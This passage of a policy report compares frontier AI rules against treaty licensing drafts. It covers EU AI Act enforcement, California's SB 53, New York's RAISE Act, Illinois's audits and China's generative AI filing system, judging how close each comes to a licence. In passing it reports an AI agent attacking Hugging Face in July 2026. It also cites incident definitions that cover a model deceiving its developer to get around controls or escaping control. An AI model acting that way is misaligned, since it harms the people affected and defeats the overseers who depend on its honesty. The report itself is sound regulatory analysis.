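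The Commission has the better argument for models that developers intend to sell in Europe. If the duty began only at release, developers would rarely have to notify anything in advance, and the words "will be met" would have little effect. The argument is much weaker for a model that the developer intends to keep for itself or sell elsewhere. Regnier's version doesn't fill that gap, because it depends on something going wrong, and a licensing treaty also has to cover training runs that go smoothly.

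Internal use is a partial exception. If a company builds a model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model counts as being on the market. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), this rule exempts models used for purely internal processes that affect nobody's rights, unless the models have systemic risk. A laboratory in Paris that used a model with systemic risk only to speed up its own research would therefore probably be covered, but one in California would not, since it would not have put anything into service in the EU.

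Because the AI Act applies to models placed on the EU market, its coverage also differs from that of the treaty drafts, which make each state responsible for what happens in its jurisdiction. The Act applies to a Californian company that trains a model in Texas and sells it in Germany, although the United States would have to license that training under the treaty drafts. It appears not to cover a company that trains in France and sells only outside the EU, even though France would be responsible for that training.

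### The Commission's powers and their first use

Articles 88 to 94 set out the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models, and Article 101 lets it fine their developers. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and other information from a developer. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, using the model's ordinary interface or further means of access, including source code. Under Article 93, it can then request that the developer take mitigation measures, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Although these are called requests, the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one.

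The first requests for information went out within a month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because 29 August was a Saturday and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had reported during the preceding week that the Commission was using its powers.

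One set of requests went to developers of the most advanced models and asked about security, testing by outside experts, and monitoring after release. A second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. According to Mätzler, the requests were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company may decline to answer a simple request about an AI system, such as a chatbot, but risks a fine if it ignores one about a general-purpose model. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* that all the leading companies that received the security questions had replied, so nobody has had to test this difference.

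OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a report, which she had not verified, that the AI Office found the documents insufficient. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them, and what the companies had changed since. Virkkunen said the companies had been reporting incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

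No fine, restriction or recall appears to have followed. In late November the Commission was still gathering information, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also describes an open letter urging EU leaders to ensure full enforcement, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and Virkkunen has said that requests for information always come first, but the powers that matter most for a treaty remain untested.

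### Answers to the first five questions

1. Who is covered? The Act covers any company or public body that puts a model above the threshold on the EU market, wherever it is based. Developers of open-source models get relief from some of the Act's paperwork, but not if the model has systemic risk. Older models have a period of grace: those on the market before 2 August 2025 need not comply until 2 August 2027, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. Models trained in Europe for use elsewhere are the main gap among commercial developers, and the Act also excludes work done solely for national security. Owners of chip clusters have no duty to notify unless they develop models themselves.

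2. Does the authority know before training begins? For a model bound for the European market it usually should, provided that the developer plans ahead and is honest. The open letter that Uuk describes complains that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute. The Commission has few other ways to learn of a run. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about its developer, but they rarely see a model while it is in training. The anonymous whistleblower channel described in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) is more promising, because an engineer may know about a run that the company has not notified.

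3. Is permission needed? No. A developer that has sent its notice may start training at once, and one that has sent nothing breaks the law by its silence and not by training. Release does not need permission either. Virkkunen said that a company which calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, as cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports. Under a licensing law that decision would belong to her officials. Under the AI Act they can only step in with a measure of their own, and the company may release the model in the meantime.

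4. Can the authority inspect? It can examine a model, though it may have trouble getting hold of one. After the American export-control orders of June 2026, the EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos, and an EU official admitted to The New Indian Express that this could happen again. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but this depends on the same disputed reading of the research exclusion. Site visits are a further difficulty. Mondaq describes a power to inspect premises and interview staff under Article 75a, but ties it to AI systems and not to the models underneath them. An inspector might therefore enter OpenAI's offices to look into ChatGPT, yet have no clear right to enter a data centre where a new model is in training. The MIRI draft would give inspectors access to a suspected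 site within 24 hours.

The AI Office is also small for the job, with about 125 staff. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, which should make it less dependent on what companies choose to show it.

5. Can the authority stop the work and punish violations? It can stop the marketing of a model. Whether it can stop training is doubtful. The best argument that it can is that Article 93 allows the Commission to request mitigation measures after an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk, and a pause in training would be an obvious measure. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators could similarly require a company to cut a model's access to the internet until it has fixed a safety problem. But the Commission would first have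 to evaluate an unfinished model, and then defend in court its view that the Act applies to one. A large run could be over before it had done the first of these.

Removing a model from the market also has limits. A recall achieves little once people have downloaded the model's weights, and Pandit points out that a company can say it has shut down the offending model and is now using a different one. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk up to €600 million for failing to notify the Commission of a training run. The Commission could not fine a company for training without permission, because the Act contains no such offence.

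## California, New York and Illinois: publication, registration and audit

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI developers, but none requires a company to get official permission before training or releasing a model. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and relies mainly on publication. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies most of SB 53 and adds a register that large developers must join before they can lawfully develop a frontier model in the state. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, adds independent audits.

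### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, after final votes of 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model with the intention of using that much computation. It is a "large" one if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

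A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. Among other things, the framework must explain how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, and how it protects unreleased model weights.

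The company decides what these rules say, and the state can fine it for breaking them. If a company promised in its framework to pause training once a model met some criterion for danger, California could enforce the promise. But the company could withdraw the promise at any time, as long as it published the new framework with a justification within 30 days.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. All frontier developers must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large ones must also summarize their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Officials may have no time to read the report before the model's release, since both can come out on the same day. A developer need not publish a report when it shares a model with outsiders mainly so that they can test it or help build it.

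Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are confidential and give the state some view of models the public has never seen.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition of an incident is narrow, and theft of weights and loss of control count only if somebody dies or is hurt. When an agent running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the damage presumably fell far short of a catastrophe, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only under the last item in the definition. That item covers a model that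 deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the basic report and report incidents, but the chapter sets no fine if they don't, because its penalty clause covers only large developers.

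### What New York changes

New York's legislature passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). According to the law firm Davis Polk, she approved it in December on condition that the legislature amend it to follow California's law more closely. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026.

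Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two states' frameworks and transparency reports identical. They cover the same subjects, but New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each one, while California asks how it "approaches" them. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter, at 72 hours. That period starts once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so a slow internal inquiry does not postpone the report. Penalties in New York can reach $3 million for each later violation. The state's legislature removed whistleblower protections from the original bill, so New York has no equivalent of California's.

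A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services administers the state's law. A developer that wants to send its internal-use summaries on a different schedule needs the office's agreement, whereas in California it only has to tell the state. Large developers share the office's running costs. EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, which carries the governor's announcement of December 2025, says that the office "will assess large frontier developers". In the statute, "assess" means charging each developer its share of these costs, not evaluating the developer.

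The office can also make rules, including further reporting or publication requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine describes its authority as broad, which is true for reporting and publication, but the law's text does not mention safety requirements. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reports that Hochul said in September 2026 that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch", but that would probably need a new statute.

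Registration opened on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and large developers must complete it by 1 January. So far, the detailed instructions seem to be guidance from the department rather than formal regulations. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* gives the example of internal-use summaries, which are due 30 days after the end of each quarter. The office is very new and made its first full-time hire in September, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

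### How near New York comes to a licence

Section 1428 of the amended act, published by the New York State Senate, bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, "in whole or in part", unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the costs.

Training without a statement is therefore unlawful in itself under New York's law, unlike training without notifying the Commission under the EU AI Act. On this point, New York's law is worded like a licensing law.

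The office, however, has no power to reject a complete statement. It prescribes the form and decides what information the statement must contain, so it can presumably treat an incomplete statement as unfiled. But the section sets no test for the developer to pass, and it does not let the office suspend or cancel a statement because of how the developer behaves. Unlike the Chinese officials whom the James Madison Institute describes, New York's officials have no approval to withhold, and a developer whose complete statement they rejected could probably get a court order against them.

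The developer may start training as soon as it has filed and paid, even if the office has not yet looked at the filing.

The statement would also contain very little information about AI. The statute requires the developer's names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts, but nothing about models, chips or training plans. A statement covers the company and lasts two years, unless the reported information changes or ownership of the model passes to someone else. A company that registered in December 2026 could begin ten training runs the following year without disclosing any of them in its statement. The office could perhaps use its power over the form to require a list of planned runs, though a developer might object that the legislature had only corporate details in mind. Even if the office prevailed, it would gain advance notice but no power to refuse a run.

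The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. That comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of any company in the large category. The attorney general could probably also seek up to $1 million, because the act penalises failure to transmit a required document. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement against unregistered companies would work.

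An injunction might be more effective. The RAISE Act leaves existing legal remedies in place, and New York's Executive Law has long allowed the attorney general to ask a court to stop repeated illegal acts in business. Since unregistered development is illegal, a judge could plausibly order an unregistered company to stop training, though the company could then end the order by filling in the registration form.

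New York's register fully has only one of the features that define a licence, which is that going ahead without clearance is unlawful. It most resembles SEC registration, except that the SEC can delay a company whose disclosures are poor. The register might satisfy a treaty duty to "regulate" frontier development, but it would not satisfy a duty to "license" it.

### Audits in Illinois and California

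SB 53 and the RAISE Act let developers decide whether to use outside evaluators, and only require them to disclose the extent to which they did. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits, which become annual in 2028. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains that auditors under the Illinois law must report where a developer has failed to comply and can face penalties themselves.

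CSIS worries that such duties could deter independent researchers, who do much of the evaluation work now. For a treaty, the duties look more like an advantage, because a state that passes a developer's figures on to other governments needs someone who has checked them and who will face consequences for checking them badly.

A company could still start and finish many training runs between annual audits, since a run of 10^26 operations can take less than two weeks. The Paypers describes the Illinois audits as checks on safety compliance, which suggests that auditors will check whether a company has followed its rules but may not assess whether its next model is safe to train. CSIS mentions no power to suspend a developer after a bad audit.

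California enacted two laws on auditing in September 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813. The 2025 draft of AB 1405 required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and follow rules of conduct. The first draft of SB 813 let developers seek certification from state-approved private bodies. Neither draft required developers to hire an auditor. If the final laws do not either, they may improve the audits that developers choose to have, but audits under SB 53 remain optional.

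### Federal rules in place of state ones

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both let a developer report incidents under federal rules instead of the state's. The state office must first adopt a regulation that names a federal law, regulation or guidance document. That document must set reporting standards substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter, and be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer then declares that it will follow the federal standard. Meeting that standard satisfies the state's reporting duty, and failing to meet it violates state law.

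A federal guidance document can qualify even if federal law does not require anyone to follow it. The state law would make such guidance binding on a developer that opts in.

New York requires developers that choose this route to send its office a copy of each report when they send the original to the federal government. California does not, so its Office of Emergency Services could stop receiving incident reports from some companies.

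These clauses cover only incident reports. If Congress created a federal licence for training, a licensed company would still need to publish its framework in California and register in New York, unless the federal law displaced the state laws. A state office could not use the clauses to accept the federal licence in place of state registration.

### The stronger provisions that legislators dropped

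CSIS compared nine frameworks: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the commitments companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine call for developers to write and publish a safety framework and to assess and mitigate risks. The provisions that would have been most useful for a licensing treaty mostly did not become law.

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and companies that run large computing clusters to know who their customers were. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contains the shutdown duty. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to developers, so neither state will learn from a cloud company that a customer has begun a very large training run.

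The original RAISE bill required developers to test a model before release for an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* notes that the bill did not quantify "unreasonable". According to CSIS, the bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that failed, but the final text has no such ban. Early versions of the bill also required outside evaluation, but this requirement was dropped after fierce opposition. California legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote.

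Even if all of these provisions had become law, California and New York would still lack the central element of a licensing system, which is official approval before work goes ahead. Under SB 1047 and the original RAISE bill, developers would have judged the risk of their own models. The provisions would have supported a licensing system by adding a second source of information about training, an outside check on developers' claims, and a tested way to switch a model off.

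CSIS attributes the losses mainly to industry opposition and suggests that other states converged on SB 53 after it became law. Newsom gave a different reason for his veto, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. His objection applies to any licence based on training compute, including those in the treaty drafts.

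This history is weaker evidence against licensing than it looks. The legislators were acting for single states, so an AI company could credibly warn them that stricter rules would send work elsewhere. A treaty that bound the main competitors would greatly weaken that argument. There has also been some movement toward stricter rules. Illinois enacted the audits that California and New York had dropped, and the governor who cut back the RAISE Act was talking about kill switches nine months after she first signed it.

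CSIS also shows the practical effect of dropping those provisions. Anthropic chose to hold back Mythos, but no authority could have compelled it to, and another company might have decided differently.

### Answers to the first five questions

| Question | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Developers above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those above $500 million in revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Frontier developers and their auditors |
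| Does the authority know before training? | No | It knows of the company but not of the run | Apparently not |
| Is permission needed? | No | No, but large developers must file and pay | No |
| Can the authority inspect? | No | No | Only through independent auditors, from 2028 |
| Can it stop the work and punish? | Fines of up to $1 million | Fines of up to $3 million, and perhaps an injunction against an unregistered developer | Penalties, which auditors can also face |

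California and New York have an advantage over the EU in coverage. Their definitions depend on training, so a company that does not release its model is still a frontier developer and must still account for internal use. The definition of a developer expressly includes someone who has only begun training and "intends to use" more than 10^26 operations. A lawyer could argue that a half-finished model is not yet a frontier model, because a frontier model is defined as one that "was trained" with that much computation, but the developer definition makes this argument weak.

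New York's law can apply to a model trained in Texas if the model operates in New York. It exempts research by the state's accredited universities, and its definition of a "person" covers only nongovernmental bodies. Officials in California and New York cannot change the compute threshold in their state's law. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature has to enact them.

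Whistleblowers are unlikely to make up for the lack of advance notice. SB 53 protects employees who work on safety risks if they report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. An engineer who knows only that a huge training run has begun has no violation to report, because the law doesn't require the company to announce it.

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives officials a right to enter a data centre or examine a model. The attorneys general of both states can demand documents under general law, but only when investigating a suspected breach, and the process is slow. New York has set up a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, to evaluate advanced AI systems and help review companies' frameworks. The RAISE Act does not oblige any developer to give the centre access to a model.

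A first violation in either state carries a fine of at most $1 million, or 0.2% of the revenue of a company that only just counts as large, while the EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Fines for several violations would add up, and a company might fear the publicity more than the money. But a developer that has registered in New York and follows its own framework can train any model it likes, and officials have no power under either state's law to interrupt the training.

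## China's algorithm and generative AI filing system

A company that wants to offer its own chatbot to the public in mainland China must file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. In practice, it must usually wait to launch the chatbot until officials have tested the model and are satisfied with its answers. The EU, California and New York impose no comparable wait. But the Chinese filing rules apply only to services for the public, so a company that trains a model and keeps it to itself does not have to file it, however large the model is.

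The Chinese term for filing, *bei'an*, means putting something on record. Whether it still means that for AI models is disputed and depends partly on which procedure a company must follow.

### Algorithm filing, security assessment and service filing

*外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026), a guide for foreign companies by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, lists four procedures that people easily confuse: algorithm filing, the security assessment, generative AI service filing, and registration for applications built on someone else's model.

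The CAC introduced algorithm filing, the oldest of the filing requirements, in March 2022 for recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video in a feed. According to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise's article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, which draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, Article 24 of the rules covers services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". Within ten working days after launching such a service, the company must report its name, the type of algorithm, its own assessment of the algorithm, and other details. Under Article 25, the authorities must accept a complete filing within 30 working days.

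In January 2023, a second set of rules extended this duty to "deep synthesis" (AI that generates or alters text, images or sound) and to companies that supply such technology to others. Baidu filed its ERNIE model twice, once for its own app and once for its business customers.

The security assessment is a separate duty under Article 27 of the 2022 rules, which requires companies to follow "relevant state provisions" without naming them. An April 2023 draft of the rules on generative AI named a specific assessment, dating from 2018 and also involving the police, and required companies to apply for it before offering a service to the public. The final text, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, took effect in August 2023. It omitted both the name of the assessment and the word "before". Article 17 of the final text requires a security assessment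 under the relevant provisions and an algorithm filing under the 2022 rules.

The CAC created a third procedure that Article 17 does not describe. Lawyers call it large model filing, and the CAC calls it generative AI service filing. One lawyer told Bit Wise, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." Algorithm filing is largely a formality, according to Bit Wise, but in the newer procedure officials test the model, often more than once.

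Registration is a lighter process for applications that directly call a model someone else has already filed. Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？* draws the line at substantial retraining. Writing prompts for a filed model or connecting it to a company's documents normally leaves the application eligible for registration. Changing the model's weights may mean filing it as a new service, though no published rule defines how much change requires a new filing.

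### From the provincial office to the national list

A company registered in Shanghai that has trained its own chatbot would typically complete the algorithm filing first and then deal with the CAC's Shanghai office, because applications start in the province where the company is registered. The lawyers' accounts conflict on whether the company or the office begins the second stage.

The company then submits a file on the model. According to *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), the file describes the model's architecture and version, how the company trained it, the computing resources, and the sources and scale of the training data, and it includes a safety assessment with test results. The attachments Bit Wise lists include the blocked keywords and the questions the company used for its tests. Sabio works for AppInChina, which sells help with these filings and benefits if they look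 difficult, but the two accounts mostly agree.

The company also opens test accounts so that officials can question the chatbot. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC hires outside agencies for this. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company retrains the model and the officials test it again. Bit Wise's sources all expected content to be the main concern. No official account describes these tests, but the technical standard that companies work from gives a good idea of what they cover. The current version, GB/T 45654-2025, covers illegal content in training data, unlawful and discriminatory answers, leaks of personal information, and vulnerabilities in the model. An earlier version, which China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024, required a model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it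 should answer. At least 90% of its answers to a broader sample had to be acceptable.

Sources also disagree about who makes the decision. Some say provincial offices run their own tests, while others say they only forward the documents to Beijing. Practice may vary by province. When a filing succeeds, the national CAC publishes the service's name, and the company must then display the model's name and filing number in its product.

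No national deadline applies to this procedure. Sabio says it can take several months. Officials in Beijing claim to be faster. According to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), they had filed 216 models by late February and were giving companies individual guidance.

A company that launches without filing risks a warning, an order to correct the breach, suspension of the AI function or removal of its app. Enforcement became more active in April 2026, when the CAC began a national campaign with unfiled models among its first targets. Mondaq describes a company that built a question-and-answer feature on a filed model and assumed it had nothing more to do, but local inspectors made it go through the procedure. In the first phase of the campaign, the authorities dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents. That total includes services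 with other breaches, such as harmful content, so the number of unfiled services is unknown. Under Article 20 of the Interim Measures, the CAC must arrange technical countermeasures against foreign services that break the rules, which in practice means blocking them.

### Whether the filing has become an approval

Bit Wise quotes two scholars of Chinese AI policy who reached opposite conclusions. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many companies now only had to register their security assessments with local offices and did not need a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan wrote that officials had begun to treat registration more like licensing, by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe. The James Madison Institute's account above matches Sheehan's.

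The written rules support Zhang's view. Article 17 sets no test for a model to pass, and the article it relies on allows filing after launch. If filing is a licence, a Chinese lawyer could also argue that the CAC had no power to create it. Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, in force since 2004, only statutes, State Council regulations or decisions, and certain local rules can create a licence. The CAC and six other departments issued the Interim Measures as ministerial rules, which fall into none of these categories.

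The way the system works in practice supports Sheehan's view. Bit Wise concluded that officials get access to models before release and can keep them offline. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a 2026 overview, also describes filing as mandatory for companies to complete before launch. According to one of Bit Wise's lawyers, nobody can formally fail, because a company that does not pass can adjust its model and try again. This is a weak argument against Sheehan, because a company that officials send back indefinitely is no better off than one they have refused, and it has no written decision to challenge in court.

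It is hard to tell how much of Apple's delay in China was due to filing. The company launched Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in the United States in October 2024. The CAC did not announce that Apple Intelligence had completed filing in China until July 2026, together with phone services from Huawei, Samsung and four others. Yesky's *苹果华为三星等品牌7款手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案* notes the long wait for Apple's users, but also mentions reports that Apple would rely on Alibaba's Qwen for the part that runs in data centres. Finding a Chinese supplier and adapting the product may account for much of the delay.

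By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 applications had completed registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice dated 20 November. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports much lower totals of 748 and 435 at the end of 2025. Some guides still quote the 30 June figures of 988 and 598.

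Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports 48 new filings in January and February. New filings rose to 133 in September and October, while new registrations rose from 46 to 224. These figures count services and applications, not models or companies, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en* (2026).

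The rate of more than two filings a day shows that the procedure is not a general ban, but a licensing system that approves many applications could produce the same rate. Judging whether the procedure works as a licence requires the number of services that applied and did not get through, which the CAC does not publish. In May 2024 the news outlet 36kr estimated that China had 305 models, of which about 45% had filed. But universities and research institutes had made 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to release them, so the estimate is weak evidence of how many applicants officials were holding back.

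Sheehan's view better describes filing by companies that release their own models, while Zhang's fits algorithm filing and probably most registrations. In practice, companies releasing their own models have to wait for a decision and officials can refuse them, which are two of the three features of a licence. The third is arguably present too, since officials treat an unfiled public service as unlawful and can suspend it. However, most of the detailed evidence comes from lawyers in 2024, who told Bit Wise that the procedure was constantly changing.

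That instability is a problem for a treaty. The CAC was considering full review only for high-risk models because it could not keep up with filings, and in August 2024 its head promised to reduce the cost to companies. A regulator that introduced a waiting requirement without changing the rules could remove it the same way, and there would be no published decision to show other governments that it had done so. China would have a stronger claim to be carrying out a duty to "license" if a statute or State Council regulation stated the requirement, the grounds for refusal and the penalty.

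### Newer measures on frontier risk

Since 2025 China has added several rules and guidelines that cover more than content, but none requires a licence for training. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, added the law's first article on AI. Article 20 commits the state to support AI research and to strengthen ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. According to Legal 500, it sets no detailed duties for companies but gives later regulations a basis in statute. A licensing rule could cite the article, although the article does not authorise one.

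The AI Safety Governance Framework, which the cybersecurity standards committee updated in September 2025, is non-binding guidance. Version 2.0 covers loss of human control and help with making weapons, two dangers the treaty drafts also address. According to Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook*, the latest version has specific provisions on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

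China's deadlines for reporting incidents are shorter than those in the United States. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* explains that measures the CAC published in September 2025 give most network operators four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident to the provincial office. The deadline for AI incidents is 72 hours in New York and usually 15 days in California. A companion guide for generative AI calls for more serious incidents to be reported immediately in certain cases, such as when they affect more than 10,000 users. Its examples are large data leaks and grave violations of "core socialist values", so a model's escape from a laboratory might not be covered unless it also caused a cybersecurity incident.

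Ethics review comes closest to a check on AI development because a committee could look at a project before any service exists. Under trial measures that took effect in March 2026, a company's own ethics committee reviews most AI projects, and outside experts may have to review certain high-risk ones. The August 2025 draft's list of high-risk projects included research on systems that steer public opinion and on highly autonomous decision-making. But the size of a training run is not on that list, and in most cases the reviewers work for the developer.

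In October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some connected with models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would also cover models deployed abroad that contain restricted technology. UDN's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記* reports that most AI technology could still be exported. The developers DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered with the authorities to publish their models openly and license them overseas. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* adds that MiniMax's registration covered some forthcoming models as well as recent ones. The Commerce Ministry may therefore learn of a model before the CAC does, but neither report suggests that it learns before training.

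China has no general AI statute. The National People's Congress, the national legislature, put AI legislation on its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft has appeared. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported on 4 November that the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's planning agency, intended to speed up the work. According to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*, agency official Wang Ruomeng promised safety standards for the whole life of a model, along with legislation on data, computing power and algorithms. Developers would have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Wang also promised transition periods and room for experiments, which makes an early ban on unlicensed training unlikely.

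Scholars have gone further than the government. A model law from a group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposes a dedicated AI regulator and licences for high-risk activities. Its 2023 version required a licence to develop the listed products as well as to supply them. The model law has no legal force, but it shows that Chinese lawyers have already considered how to license development, so a treaty would not have to introduce the idea.

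### Answers to the first five questions

1. Who is covered? The filing rules cover providers of generative AI to the public in mainland China, including those that work through an API, the interface by which other companies' software calls a model. In principle the service must also be able to influence opinion or mobilise people, but officials interpret this broadly. Neither compute nor dangerous capability matters. A small public chatbot trained with 10^22 FLOP would have to file, while a model trained with 10^27 FLOP and used only to automate its developer's research would not. Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts research and internal use that involve no service to the domestic public, a gap that matters even more for state and military laboratories.

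Whether the Measures cover sales to businesses is disputed. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that a service for a few named customers who use it only internally may fall outside them, while a standard product sold to any business may be covered. Bit Wise suggests that companies might launch abroad first while they wait for filing results at home. Under a treaty based on where training happens, a model trained in China should count equally whether it is sold there or only overseas.

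2. Does the authority know before training begins? No. The CAC first learns about a model from these procedures when a company prepares to release it. The file then contains much of what the MIRI draft would require, including the training data and computing resources, but the run is already over. An ethics committee might know earlier, but the filing rules do not oblige it to inform the CAC.

3. Is permission needed? Not for training under the filing rules. For the public release of a company's own model, the answer in practice is usually yes, which puts China closer to licensing than the EU or any American state. An authority could adapt the offices, application forms and testing staff for a training licence. It would have to write new criteria, because a test of whether a chatbot gives acceptable answers about politics does not establish whether a training run is within a treaty's limits.

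4. Can the authority inspect? It can question a model before release, and Article 19 of the Interim Measures obliges providers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors and to give them technical help. These powers concern providers of public services. They do not amount to a right to enter a data centre during training, or to examine a model that its developer never offers to anyone. Courts can obtain some records too. According to National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First National Judicial Rules on AI Disputes*, guidance from September 2026 makes developers who deny copyright infringement produce records of their training process, which gives them a reason to keep such records.

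5. Can the authority stop the work and punish violations? It can stop a public service quickly, and the 2026 campaign shows that it is willing to act on a large scale. The fines are small by comparison. Under the 2022 rules, a company that fails to file an algorithm and then refuses to correct the breach, or whose case is serious, faces at most 100,000 yuan, or about $14,000. For a frontier developer, losing access to the Chinese market would matter far more. Neither penalty applies to training alone. Chinese officials could probably halt a large run by telling the company to stop, but the filing rules do not make the run unlawful, and other parties to a treaty could not tell from them when officials would intervene.

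## Compute and revenue thresholds that do not match

The EU, California, New York and South Korea all use training compute to decide which developers their laws cover, but they don't all count the same computation, and the EU's threshold is a tenth of the others'. The thresholds in the MIRI draft are lower still. China's filing rules do not depend on training compute.

| Law or draft | Line | What counts towards it | Further tests |
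|---|---|---|---|
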